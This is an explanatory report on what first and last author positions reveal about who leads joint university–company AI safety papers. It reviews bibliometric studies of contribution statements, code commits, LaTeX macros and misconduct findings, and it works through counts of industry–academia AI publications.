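# First and last authors as evidence of who leads university–lab AI safety papers

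## What do the first and last names on a machine learning paper signify?

In most sciences, the order of names on a paper gives some information about who did what. In experimental machine learning, readers take the first author to be the person who did most of the work and the writing, and the last author to be the senior researcher who supervised.

The convention matters for AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, because universities and companies do a good deal of that research together. Here, "lab" means a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Professors also call their own teams labs, but this report calls those "research groups". A joint safety paper is an AI safety paper with at least one author at a university and at least one at a lab. The person who led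 it may have been a company employee, a doctoral student working with a professor, or a student spending a few months at the company. If the paper includes no statement of who led it, the first and last names are the obvious place to look.

### The usual order and its origins

Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026), in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, call the usual arrangement a "sentinel" order. The first author typically contributed the most, the last author is the main supervisor, and the others are listed between them, mostly in order of decreasing contribution. The three work in data visualisation and human–computer interaction, which are closely related to machine learning. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) interprets author order the same way in computer science in general, where authors' measured share of the writing falls from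 the first name onwards.

On university papers, the first author is usually a student and the last an advisor. In *Checklist for research ethics in Stat+ML*, Ramdas, a professor of statistics and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, describes a personal rule: on a paper by a student and a faculty member, the student goes first, "since they have more to gain than me". If there is no student or postdoc (a researcher in a temporary post after the doctorate), whoever led the writing goes first. Ramdas estimates that a first author spends between a hundred and a thousand hours on a paper, and would offer authorship to somebody who spent ten to twenty-five, so a middle author can have done only a few days' work. The rule also rests partly on career need, so even a conscientious professor may not assign first place purely by contribution.

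Researchers tend to move from first author to last author over their careers. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, traced 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada through some 200,000 publications. The professors' share of last-author papers rose after they were hired, and the balance between first and last authorship settled around the eighth year. Of those with careers longer than six years, 70.1% had a larger share of first-author papers in their first three years than in the next three. Way and colleagues link the shift to training graduate students. Their data cover only professors. Researchers at company labs don't face tenure decisions and usually have no doctoral students, so it is only a reasonable guess that they also move towards last place as they become more senior.

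In *Programmers, Professors, and Parasites*, Solomon (2009) found that neither of computer science's two main professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE, had issued a standard for author order. Solomon described practice as a hodgepodge of habits from older fields and the policies of particular research groups. Solomon also counted author lists in DBLP, a large bibliography of computer science, and found that the ratio of alphabetical to non-alphabetical lists fell from about 1:1 in 1996 to 1:2 ten years later. Solomon considered several causes but settled on none. They included the growth of conferences in the mid-1990s and a 1995 national ranking of doctoral programmes in which a department's score rose with its number of first-author papers but hardly at all with its other papers.

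Solomon's counts show that teams were growing, which may explain some of that fall. A list of *n* names has *n*! possible orders and only one is alphabetical, so chance alone would put the names in alphabetical order on half of two-author papers, a sixth of three-author papers and one in twenty-four four-author papers.

The history of last-author prestige is clearer outside computer science. *Author Sequence and Credit for Contributions in Multiauthored Publications* (Tscharntke, Hochberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how ecologists informally copied the practice from biomedicine. It names the practice the "first-last-author-emphasis" norm and proposes that evaluators give the last author half as much credit as the first. Computer science may also have adopted the norm from biomedicine, but there is little direct evidence. *A Systematic Review of Research on the Meaning, Ethics and Practices*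 (Marušić, Bošnjak and Jerončić, 2011) covers 118 studies of authorship and finds the same broad expectation that the first author contributed the most and the last author is senior. However, most of those studies came from health research and the social sciences, and many had weak methods.

### When the order means something else

Theoretical computer science follows mathematics in listing authors alphabetically. Demaine and Demaine (2023) explain in *Every Author as First Author* that when people solve a problem by talking it through, a failed idea can matter as much as a successful one, and nobody can rank the contributions afterwards. Agreeing on alphabetical order at the outset avoids arguments over ranking. The Joint Mathematics Meetings' *Joint Research and its Publication* reports that almost 60% of joint mathematics papers from 2009 to 2013 listed authors alphabetically, and that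 mathematicians have no general notion of a "first author publication".

Alphabetical author order is a smaller problem in machine learning than it looks. Way and colleagues found that 11.2% of the journals and conferences in their data had alphabetical author lists more than twice as often as chance would predict, a statistically significant difference. These venues included all the top theory conferences but none of the top machine learning conferences. A joint safety paper on a theoretical topic could still follow the alphabetical custom, and readers may be unable to tell if the list is short, since two or three names can easily be in alphabetical order by chance.

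An equal-contribution note, usually an asterisk and a footnote, states that two or more authors share a position, which makes it harder to identify a single first or last author. Xu (2026), in *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship*, collected about 480,000 biomedical papers with such notes, published between 2010 and 2024. The annual number rose sharply after 2017 and reached 94,690 in 2024. Two people shared the credit in 73% of cases, and the marked names cluster at the front of the list, with a smaller cluster at the end. These figures do not transfer to machine learning, though papers in that field use the same kind of note. If a doctoral student and a lab employee share first place, the paper has first authors at both a university and a lab, but a count based only on the first printed name will record just one of them. Ramdas suggests that the two swap places on their next paper,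 which is fair to them but doesn't help someone who reads only one of the papers.

Last authorship can also be shared. Solen and colleagues describe "co-senior" authorship, in which the last few authors have equal standing, and say it is rarer than shared first authorship. Demaine and Demaine mention footnotes that mark several people as having "jointly supervised" the work. On a university–lab safety paper, these supervisors could well be a professor and a lab researcher, in which case who is listed last depends on a private agreement between them.

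Some last authors are not senior. *Some Views on Joint Authorship in Scientific Papers*, a note by a Caltech engineer (Murray, 1992, revised 2022), puts the main writer first and the others either in alphabetical order or by contribution, so the last author may have done the least. Readers can mistake such an author for a senior one. hidemyname (2019), a computer scientist asking for advice on an academic forum, mentioned a friend who had helped run some experiments, appeared last on the paper, and then received emails from strangers who took him for a professor.

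Many journals also name a corresponding author, who deals with the journal and answers questions about the paper. This person is usually listed first or last. *Last and corresponding authorship practices in ecology* (Duffy, 2017) found that in four ecology and evolution journals in 2016, the corresponding author was the first author on 77% to 90% of papers and the last author on 9% to 18%. A reader who looks only at the first and last names will miss the occasional corresponding author in the middle. The label is of limited use in machine learning. *Author Mentions in Science News Reveal Widespread Disparities Across Name-inferred Ethnicities* (2020) could not retrieve a corresponding author for about one paper in seven, and attributes the gap mainly to fields such as computer science that have no norm of designating one.

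Position loses its meaning in very long author lists. Solomon's example is a 2002 paper in which IBM and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced a supercomputer, which had 115 authors, or about one for every six lines of text. Reports that introduce a new frontier model can list several hundred authors. Some labs group these under headings such as "core contributors" and "contributors" and order each group alphabetically or at random, so the heading matters rather than who comes first or last.

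### Four meanings of "leading"

Even when a paper follows the usual author order, "led the work" can mean having the idea, doing the work, supervising it, or setting the agenda and providing the resources. In a small research group, one professor may do three of these and a student the fourth. In a joint safety paper, these roles can be split between institutions, because a lab may have computing power and unreleased models that a university group lacks.

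The Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, separates most of these. Many journals use its 14 roles in contribution statements, which describe what each author did. "Conceptualization" covers ideas and research goals. Several roles cover the work itself, including "investigation" (running the experiments), "software" and "writing – original draft". "Supervision" covers oversight and mentorship, "funding acquisition" covers money, and "resources" covers computing and materials. CRediT has no role for setting the wider agenda, meaning which problems a group or company works on.

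By convention, the first author is the person who did the work, but fields differ on whether that person also conceived the project. Stanford Medicine's *Who's on first* (2021) describes the first author as the person who conceived and performed most of the research. In parts of physics, the last author typically conceived and directed the project, while the first author carried it out. Machine learning has no written rule on this.

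Last place is supposed to show supervision, but sources differ on whether it also shows who funded the work. Tscharntke and colleagues report that readers assume the last author to be the driving force "both intellectually and financially", and add that this assumption sometimes benefits people who were not. Murray does not think that holding the grant is enough to make someone an author. So the person who funded a project, or decided that it should exist, may be listed last, in the middle, or not at all.

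Researchers who count "leaders" across many papers have to choose one definition, and their choices differ. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) counts first or corresponding authors as leaders. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) defines the project leader as the last author, having estimated that only 1.58% of the papers it covered intentionally listed authors alphabetically. If a student is the first and corresponding author of a paper and a professor is the last author, the student is the leader under the 2026 definition and the professor is the leader under the 2024 definition.

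Solen and colleagues' own paper is a good test case because they published a statement of who did what. McNutt, the last author, developed, ran and funded the study and analysed the results. Solen, the first author, gave feedback on the design and analysed the data. Both wrote large parts of the text. They spent considerable time on the author order and put McNutt last to reflect his role as principal investigator, the researcher in charge of a project. A reader relying on the convention would have correctly guessed that McNutt supervised the study but badly underestimated how much of the work he did.

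### Where the first and last authors work

Each name on a joint safety paper also comes with an institution. Four arrangements are common. In academic-led work, a university student or postdoc does the research and a professor supervises, with lab staff assisting. In staff-led work, lab employees do the research and supervise it, with academics assisting. Intern-led work is a university student's project during a stay at a lab, under a host there, often with the student's academic advisor as a coauthor. Fellow-led work is a project by a participant in a research fellowship, such as MATS or Anthropic Fellows, under a mentor who may work at a lab.

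The table crosses the employer of the first author with that of the last.

| | Last author at a university | Last author at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| **First author at a university** | Academic-led work with lab staff in the middle; an intern's project on which the academic advisor took last place | An intern's project under a lab host; a fellow's project under a lab mentor; a student's university project on which a lab collaborator received the senior place |
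| **First author at a lab** | A graduate who finished a university project after joining the lab; lab staff working with a professor as senior adviser; an intern who gave the lab as affiliation, with the academic advisor last | Staff-led work with academics in the middle; an intern or fellow who gave the lab as affiliation |

Every cell in the table fits more than one arrangement. People with two affiliations, such as a professor who works part-time at a lab, make the table even harder to interpret because they could go under either heading.

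The combination of a university author first and a lab author last is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a doctoral student spends a summer at a lab. Their host proposes the problem, arranges access to the models and meets the student every week. The student writes the paper, lists the university as their affiliation, and puts the host last. A fellow who is also enrolled at a university can produce the same combination, though the fellowship paid for their time and the lab may not have.

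Suppose instead that the student had the idea and did the work at the university under a professor, and that a lab researcher joined later with advice and some computing credit. The team might still list the lab researcher last, out of courtesy or because the lab researcher is the most senior person involved. Some groups do something similar deliberately. When a paper has outside collaborators and shared first authorship, the Dean Lab, an academic research group, often prefers the author printed first and the last senior author to come from different teams, to show how closely the teams worked together, according to its *Authorship and Publication Expectations*.

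The lab supervised the intern's project, provided the resources and may have chosen the question. A professor supervised the other student's project, with help from the lab. Readers can sometimes tell the two papers apart by a footnote about an internship. The professor's name often doesn't help, because an academic advisor may well be listed second from last on both.

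## How well does author position match who did and who directed the work?

Researchers have tested the convention by comparing author order with other records of who did what: contribution statements, private estimates that authors gave to funders, traces in a paper's code and text files, and the findings of misconduct investigations. On this evidence, the first author usually did most of the hands-on work. The evidence that the last author supervised the work is much weaker, mainly because hardly anyone has tested this directly.

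### What authors report about themselves

In 2017 Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared author order with the contribution statements of about 12,000 articles from PLOS, an open-access publisher, and surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. Their universities each published a summary. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* reports that author order often did not match the contribution statements. The University of Passau's *Whose name comes first?* adds that the risk of misreading roles from author order grows with team size and is higher for certain types of authors. Neither summary gives the shares of first and last authors who conceived, performed or wrote up the research, so the size of the mismatch is unclear from them.

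When author order and contribution statements disagree, it isn't obvious which is wrong. The statements usually list kinds of work but not how much of it each person did. If four authors all "performed the experiments", a reader can't tell who spent a year on them and who spent an afternoon. The statements also leave out which task mattered most. Sauermann and Haeussler think this varies between projects, which would explain why some teams give the prominent places to people who did mainly empirical work and others give them to people who supplied the concepts. Only a minority of the authors they surveyed found statements more useful than author order. Respondents used the statements to learn what skills each person brought, and the order to judge how much each person did.

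Corrêa, Silva and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authors contribution in scientific manuscripts*, worked out which tasks go with which position. They collected about 80,000 articles that the journal *PLOS ONE* published between 2006 and 2014, and discarded 15,787 that they could not use. On papers with many authors, the pattern depended on the task:

- Performing the experiments was most common among first authors and became steadily rarer towards the end of the list.
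- Designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing the paper were common at both ends of the list and rarer in the middle.
- Collecting the data, which in their coding includes supplying materials and analysis tools, became more common from the first author to the second-last. Last authors did less of it than the second-last but more than the first.

If joint safety papers follow the same pattern, a lab employee who mainly provided computing power or access to a model would tend to appear late in the list but not last. They may well not follow it, since most PLOS papers are biomedical and the materials contributed are things like reagents.

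*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) uses 46,910 claims from 2016 to 2021 by applicants to two Canadian funding schemes, one for doctoral students and one for postdocs. Applicants had to state what percentage of the work they had contributed to each of their publications, choosing from bands ten points wide. Their coauthors never saw the answers, which makes them more candid than contribution statements, which are public and usually need coauthors' agreement.

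On two-author papers, first authors claimed 79% of the work on average and second authors claimed 49%. These add up to 128%, so the applicants clearly overstated their shares. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre assume that people exaggerate by the same proportion in every position, which means the averages can be scaled down to about 62% and 38%. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar split, roughly 60% and 40%, using a quite different record: counts of tasks in public statements. For three-author papers, the scaled averages are 50%, 26% and 24%. On longer lists, the claims drop steeply after the first author, flatten out, and rise again for the last.

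Donner and Vincent-Lamarre also tested several formulas for dividing credit. A formula that gives all authors equal shares had a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the claims (1 is a perfect match). One that gives each author twice the credit of the next reached 0.75. Results for the natural sciences and engineering were very similar to those for all fields together.

The rise at the end of the list deserves less weight than the drop after the first name, because every applicant was early in their career. The figures for last authors come from applicants who were listed last on a paper, and they are probably not typical last authors. The convention is supposed to describe professors, but no professors gave estimates.

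Corrêa and colleagues reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this inequality. They calculated an "effective number" of authors for each paper, which equals the actual number if everyone contributed equally and falls towards one if a single person did everything. If *c* is an author's share of all the tasks claimed on a paper, the effective number is

exp(−Σ *c* ln *c*).

Papers with 22 authors had about 20 effective authors on average, but this doesn't show that the work was shared almost evenly, because the formula is not very sensitive to unequal shares. If three authors have shares of 50%, 26% and 24%, it gives 2.83 effective authors, even though the first author did as much as the other two combined. The measure also counts every task equally, so writing one paragraph counts as much as writing the whole paper.

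### Traces in the code

Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025), in *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, used code records instead of authors' own reports to study who worked on research software. They paired articles with their code repositories on GitHub and identified which authors had changed the code. Usernames often differ from the names on papers, so they trained a language model to match them, using 2,999 pairs of authors and accounts labelled by hand. In testing, about 94% of the model's matches were correct, and it found 95% of the true ones.

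They then narrowed the data to papers with three to eleven authors, at least one citation, and a repository that contained code and had no changes more than 90 days after publication. This left 19,900 papers. Among these, 69.8% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 9.7% of middle authors and 7.6% of last authors. The gap held in every research domain and article type. A typical paper had nearly five authors, only one of whom had contributed code.

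This result is probably the most relevant to machine learning, where running an experiment largely means writing and running code. Before narrowing their sample, Brown and colleagues had 138,596 papers, of which 129,615 came from Papers with Code, a site that links papers, many of them in machine learning, to their software.

The measure treats anyone who saved a change to the code as a contributor, so someone who corrected a typo counts the same as someone who wrote the whole program. In 28.6% of the papers, at least one person who worked on the code did not match any author. Brown and colleagues checked 200 of these people and judged that 39% were not authors, 30.5% were probably authors the model had missed, and the rest were unclear. None of the 19,900 papers had shared first authors, so the result can't be used to interpret equal-contribution notes. If a company lab develops its code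 on internal systems and publishes it in one upload, the public repository shows only who uploaded it.

### Traces in the text

Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, looked at the writing. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science mostly write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets authors define their own shortcuts, called macros. An author might define a short command for a symbol that comes up often and then carry it from paper to paper. Yang and colleagues treat these habits as a kind of signature:

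1. They took 1.6 million LaTeX files from the preprint site arXiv, covering 1991 to 2023, and recorded which macros had appeared in each author's papers.
2. For each paper, they credited every macro to the coauthors who had used it before. If several had, those authors shared the credit.
3. They divided each author's credited macros by the total for the paper, which gave an estimate of that author's share of the writing.

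For example, a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner contained 40 macros that matched Lindner's earlier work and 8 that matched Huber's, so the estimate is that Lindner did five-sixths of the writing and Huber one-sixth.

The method estimated contributions for 730,914 papers. First authors contributed the most, and contributions fell with each later position, except that in large teams last authors contributed more than middle ones. Yang and colleagues also analyzed 76,749 computer science papers separately and found that contributions fell sharply from the first author onwards. In economics, where authors are often listed alphabetically, contributions varied little with position.

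Yang and colleagues compared the estimates with 1,276 self-reports from authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% had reported writing, but the method identified only 69% of those who had reported writing. A second comparison used editing histories from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor. It covered only two papers, and the correlation of 0.50 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

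They also treat the fall in estimated shares with author order, which the convention predicts, as evidence that the method works. This is a reasonable way to test the macros, but it would be circular to then use the macros to test the convention.

The method's errors probably work against first authors. A student writing a first paper has no earlier macros to match, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias against junior authors. The method favors professors because it credits people with macros from any paper they have coauthored. A professor who signs all of a research group's papers builds up a long list, including macros that students typed. The lead of first authors is therefore probably real and may be larger than measured. The advantage of last authors over middle ones is more doubtful, because it could partly reflect their longer lists. The Huber and Lindner example has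 a similar weakness, because Lindner had 195 different macros on record to Huber's 26 and may simply use a lot of macros.

Yang and colleagues' main conclusion is that first authors concentrate on technical sections, such as methods and results, while last authors concentrate on conceptual ones, such as the introduction and discussion. This doesn't show that last authors supply the ideas, because the calculation measures how each author's own macros are spread across the paper. A last author who wrote three sentences, all in the introduction, would count as highly focused on the introduction even if the first author wrote the rest of it.

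### Who was responsible for misconduct

*Scientific misconduct and accountability in teams* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) uses findings from the US Office of Research Integrity rather than authors' accounts of themselves. The office oversees misconduct investigations in research with federal health funding, and its published findings name the person responsible. The study covers 80 cases involving 184 biomedical papers. The guilty person was the first author in 65% of instances, the last author in 18%, the second author in 7%, and another middle author in 9%.

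After adjusting for team size, year of publication and who was the corresponding author, they found that first authors were 37.8 percentage points more likely than middle authors to be responsible. Last authors were 8 points more likely than middle authors, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results barely changed when they left out cases where the accused person had denied the finding or appealed.

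Most people who fabricate data need to be close to it, so the 65% figure for first authors fits the view that they do the hands-on work. But Hussinger and Pellens point out that the authors with the most to gain from a paper also have the strongest motive to cheat, and first authors have a great deal to gain, so the figure reflects motive as well as access to the data. The low figure for last authors is little evidence about who was in charge, because a professor can direct a project for years without touching the raw data.

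### Who had the idea and who supervised

Author order is a poor guide to who had the idea, partly because so many authors claim a share in it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, examined 141,550 PLOS papers from 2007 to 2015 and counted the authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments". On average, 54% of a paper's authors had done so. Both authors had done so on 5,651 of the two-author papers, and only one author had on the other 1,905. Zhao and colleagues excluded papers on which every author claimed every task, and including them would raise these figures.

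The first and last authors are both likely to be in this large group, which agrees with what Corrêa and colleagues found about experimental design. But some middle authors are in it too, and Zhao and colleagues cite Sauermann and Haeussler as evidence that middle authors increasingly help to generate ideas. "Conceived and designed" can mean anything from inventing the project to suggesting a control condition in a meeting.

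In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) tried to separate leaders from supporters using 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They used software to pick out the verbs, then grouped activities that the same people tended to do. The "lead" group contained conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing. The "direct support" group contained activities such as performing, collecting and analysing, and a third group contained lighter help, such as commenting and editing. A paper's "L-ratio" is the fraction of its authors who played a lead role. It averaged between 0.38 and 0.45 in the four journals, or about two leaders on a five-author paper.

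Lead authors were only 10% to 20% more likely than average to hold positions such as first or corresponding author. The definition of a leader explains much of why this connection is weak. Somebody who helped to write the paper counts as a leader, while somebody who ran all the experiments and analysed all the data but did not write counts as a supporter. The definition also groups supervising with writing, so it can't distinguish a professor who supervised from a student who wrote. Xu and colleagues give no figure for last authors.

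In *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) also estimated the L-ratio for 16.4 million papers without contribution statements, using a model with a precision and recall of about 79%. These estimates can't be used to test author order because the researchers used first authorship as one of their signs that someone had led the research.

Even basic estimates of how many authors are leads disagree. In *Not Just Large*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the same list of lead activities to 150,817 papers in PLOS journals and *PNAS*. In about half of the papers, more than three-quarters of the authors counted as leads. This is very hard to reconcile with the average shares of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 for *PNAS* that Xu and colleagues report. The two samples overlap in journals and years, so the two teams' software most likely parses the statements differently.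 If Liu and colleagues are right, so many authors count as leads that the label hardly distinguishes them.

None of these studies measures supervision separately. PLOS statements of the period typically listed five tasks: conceiving and designing the experiments, performing them, analysing the data, contributing materials or tools, and writing. These did not include supervision, so a professor who met a student every week for two years had no obvious way to record that work, and researchers can't recover it from the statements.

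The remaining evidence is indirect. Last authors seldom write code or run experiments, but they often help with design and writing. A supervisor would fit this pattern, but so would a senior colleague who discussed the plan once and edited the draft.

Large studies nevertheless assume that author position shows who did and who directed the work. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* treats last authors as project leaders after checking only for deliberate alphabetical order, which it found to be rare. That rarity removes one reason to doubt that last authors lead, but it is not positive evidence that they do. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* treats first authorship as a sign of "intellectual leadership", but the code and text studies support only the narrower claim that first authors carry out the work.

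### Do the results apply to joint safety papers?

Most of the evidence comes from outside computer science.

| Study | Record of who did what | Fields covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sauermann and Haeussler | Contribution statements | PLOS journals, mainly biomedical |
| Corrêa and colleagues | Contribution statements | *PLOS ONE*, mainly biomedical |
| Zhao and colleagues | Contribution statements | 75% clinical medicine and biomedical research; no category for computer science |
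| Xu and colleagues | Contribution statements | Four general science journals |
| Donner and Vincent-Lamarre | Private percentage estimates | All fields; no separate figures for computer science |
| Hussinger and Pellens | Misconduct findings | Biomedical only |
| Brown and colleagues | Changes to code | Mostly papers from Papers with Code, many of them in machine learning |
| Yang and colleagues | LaTeX macros | Fields that use LaTeX, with 76,749 computer science papers analysed separately |

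The two studies that measure hands-on work most directly also cover the most computer science, which makes them useful for judging first authors. The best evidence on last authors' role in design and writing is biomedical and might not apply to AI safety papers.

None of these studies separately examines teams that span a university and a company. The closest is *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021), which compares computer science teams from universities, from companies, and from both. It measures members' seniority by career length and does not examine author position. Mixed teams had more senior members, larger differences in seniority within the team, and more citations than the other two kinds.

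This finding is some reason for caution about last authors on joint papers, since a team with more senior people has more plausible supervisors for the one last place. The biomedical studies help little here because they don't examine where each senior author works.

First authorship is easier to interpret. Someone still has to write the code and run the experiments, and there is no obvious reason why a second institution would stop that person from being listed first. If a joint safety paper has a single first author and an author list of ordinary length, it is reasonable to assume that the first author did the most hands-on work. That doesn't justify assuming the project was the first author's idea, since the last author and several people in between may have an equal claim to it.

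The last author is a sensible first guess for the supervisor, but a contribution statement or some other record is needed to confirm it. The evidence does not support using either first or last position to infer who chose the research agenda or paid for the computing. The only relevant pattern is that people who supply materials and tools tend to appear late in the middle of the list, so a reader who looks only at the first and last authors will often miss them.

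## Who comes first and last in university–company AI papers as a whole?

The first author lists a university on roughly four in five AI papers that universities and companies write together. Figures for last authors are much less complete. The available counts cover companies of every kind, most of which don't develop frontier models, so "joint paper" here means any AI paper with at least one author at a university and at least one at a company.

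### How common are joint papers?

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints posted on arXiv between 2021 and 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify each paper as academic, company or mixed based on its authors' affiliations. Where the affiliations were unclear, they also gave the model the authors' email domains. They checked 100 papers by hand and found the model had classified 93% correctly.

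The model couldn't classify about a third of the full set. Maganur and Kejriwal looked up 50 of the unclassified papers from each year and assumed the rest divided in the same proportions. With that correction, the number of joint papers rose from 3,332 in 2021 to 12,380 in 2025, while their share of all preprints hardly changed, from 27% to 28%. The 2025 share is fairly uncertain. Of the 50 papers they looked up for that year, 15 were joint, and a sample of that size is compatible with an overall share of about 24% to 33%.

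Companies seldom publish AI research alone. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts 16,226 papers with a company author in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Only 1,574 of these had no authors from anywhere else.

University and company researchers nevertheless write together far less than they would if teams formed at random. If a share *p* of all authors are academics and the rest work at companies, a randomly assembled paper with *k* authors is joint with probability

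1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.7 and five authors, the expected rate is 83%. Maganur and Kejriwal made this calculation for each month's papers. Even after the correction for unplaced papers, joint papers typically appeared at only 33% to 47% of the expected rate. They see this as evidence of a divide between the two sectors. The standard is demanding, though, because most people write with colleagues at their own institution, and researchers at two different universities would probably fall short of it too.

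### First authors

The most direct count comes from Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*. They downloaded 20,549 papers from AAAI and IJCAI, two large general AI conferences, covering 2010 to 2023. They worked from the PDFs because publication databases often miss conference papers or leave out the affiliations. Their procedure had four steps:

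1. A program called GROBID extracted the affiliations from each PDF, which gave 25,581 distinct strings of text. The same university could appear in many forms, some with a department or a street address attached.
2. A second program, S2AFF, matched these strings to the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions. It found a good match for 22,408 of them, which came down to 2,648 institutions.
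3. The registry assigns each institution one of eight types. Yamauchi and Katsurai treated "company" as industry and the other seven types as academic.
4. For the strings without a good match, they compared the results of three automatic methods: a set of labelled lists and keywords, the web domains that a Google search returned, and a trained classifier. If the three disagreed, one of four people looked up the institution.

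A paper counted as joint if it listed at least one university and one company affiliation. This gave 1,919 joint papers, about 9% of the total. Universities supplied half of the first authors in 2010. Their share peaked in 2012 and has stayed at about 80% since. The 2010 split probably means little, because there were few joint papers then. Even in 2011, the most prolific company, Microsoft Research Asia, had only 15.

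GROBID sometimes omits affiliations, so the true number of joint papers is probably higher, though this affects the 80% figure only if the missing papers differ from the rest in who comes first. "Academic" includes nonprofits and government bodies, so a paper by a company and an independent nonprofit would count as joint even if no university took part. Yamauchi and Katsurai give no rule for a first author who lists both a university and a company.

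A second figure, for NLP, is close to theirs. *Exploring the Relationship Between Team Institutional Composition and Novelty in Academic Papers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,812 papers with two or more authors from three leading NLP conferences between 1979 and 2021. It doesn't report the first authors of joint papers separately, but we can calculate them from its totals. Academics were first authors on 12,803 papers, and 10,345 papers had only academic authors. That leaves 2,458 joint papers with an academic first author, or 77% of the 3,176 joint papers. The same subtraction for companies gives 716 joint papers with a company first author, or 23%.

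Chen and colleagues also state that joint papers made up 16% of their sample, but their own count of 3,176 works out to 21%. The count is probably correct, because the three groups' counts add up to the full sample, give or take one paper.

### First and last authors together

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) sorted 29,131 joint university–company papers from major AI conferences between 2005 and 2020 into four classes by where the first and last authors worked. Affiliations came from Microsoft Academic Graph, a large publication database. The study counted first or last authors with both a university and a company affiliation as academics. This applied to 1,277 cases, about 4% of the total, and leaving them out did not change the findings.

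The number of papers rose in all four classes. It rose fastest in the two classes with a university first author, whether the last author worked at a university or a company. Liang and colleagues plot the yearly numbers but don't state them, so the exact share of each class is hard to work out.

They also compared the classes on citations and novelty. They counted a paper as high impact if it was among the 10% most cited AI papers of its year, and as novel if it cited combinations of journals and conferences that rarely appear together in other papers' references.

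| First author | Last author | Growth | Impact | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | University | Faster | Lower, and declining | High |
| University | Company | Faster | Lower than with companies at both ends | Low |
| Company | University | Slower | Lower than with companies at both ends | Highest |
| Company | Company | Slower | Highest | Low |

Papers with company researchers as both first and last authors were also the most "disruptive", meaning that later papers tended to cite them but not their references.

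In the novelty column, papers with a university last author were more novel and papers with a company last author more conventional, wherever the first author worked. This is what we would expect if last authors shape which problems a team takes on and which literature it draws from. The pattern is worth noting because there is so little direct evidence about last authors.

The difference in novelty may come from subfield rather than from the last author's influence. Liang and colleagues adjusted for subfield, team size and seniority when they compared academic, company and joint teams in general, but they report no such adjustment for the four classes of joint paper. Novelty scores vary widely by subfield, with robotics scoring far higher than NLP. If company last authors are more common in NLP and university last authors in robotics, the same pattern would appear even if last authors had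 no influence.

The impact column has a similar problem, because company teams have more computing power, more data and better-known names, any of which could bring in citations. Liang and colleagues also assume that the first and last authors lead a paper, so their results can't confirm it.

Their data may be less reliable than those of Yamauchi and Katsurai, who list Microsoft Academic Graph among the databases that sometimes lack complete records or affiliations. Missing affiliations would matter most for joint papers, because a joint paper can look purely academic if the database omits one author's employer.

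### Does an academic first author mean that academia leads?

Yamauchi and Katsurai conclude from the 80% figure that academia mainly leads these collaborations. This could be read as a modest claim or a much stronger one.

It is reasonable to infer from the studies of code and writing that someone with a university affiliation did most of the hands-on work on most joint papers. A stronger claim is that academics start or direct these projects more often than their share of the team would suggest. The 80% figure can't support that claim unless we also know how many academics were on the teams.

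Suppose every joint paper had four academics and one company researcher, listed in random order. An academic would come first on 80% of papers. When an academic came first, three of the remaining four authors would be academics, so 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% of papers would have academics at both ends. Another 20% would have an academic first and the company researcher last, and 20% the reverse. Random ordering would therefore produce exactly the same headline figure.

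The result depends heavily on the mix of authors. The table gives the outcome of random ordering for three different teams of five.

| Team | University author first | University first, university last | University first, company last | Company first, university last | Company first, company last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 academics, 1 company researcher | 80% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 academics, 2 company researchers | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
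| 2 academics, 3 company researchers | 40% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If most teams look like the first row, we would expect exactly 80% by chance, but if they look like the second or third, academics come first much more often than we would expect from their share of the authors.

To find out, someone would need the number of authors from each side on every joint paper. If a paper has *a* academics among *n* authors, random ordering puts an academic first with probability *a*/*n*. The average of *a*/*n* over all the joint papers is the share that would have an academic first by chance, and only the part of the 80% above it would show that academics tend to get first place. Neither Yamauchi and Katsurai nor Liang and colleagues report this average, but Yamauchi and Katsurai have released their affiliation data, so someone else may be able to calculate it.

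Other sources don't supply the missing benchmark. Maganur and Kejriwal assume that half of the authors on joint papers are academics, but they chose that split to simplify their own calculation and did not measure it. If it were right, the benchmark would be 50% and a figure of 80% would be striking. They did measure team size, and joint papers in 2025 averaged 6.4 authors after the correction for unplaced papers. On a team of that size, 80% would match chance if there were about five academics and slightly more than one company researcher, which would not be unusual.

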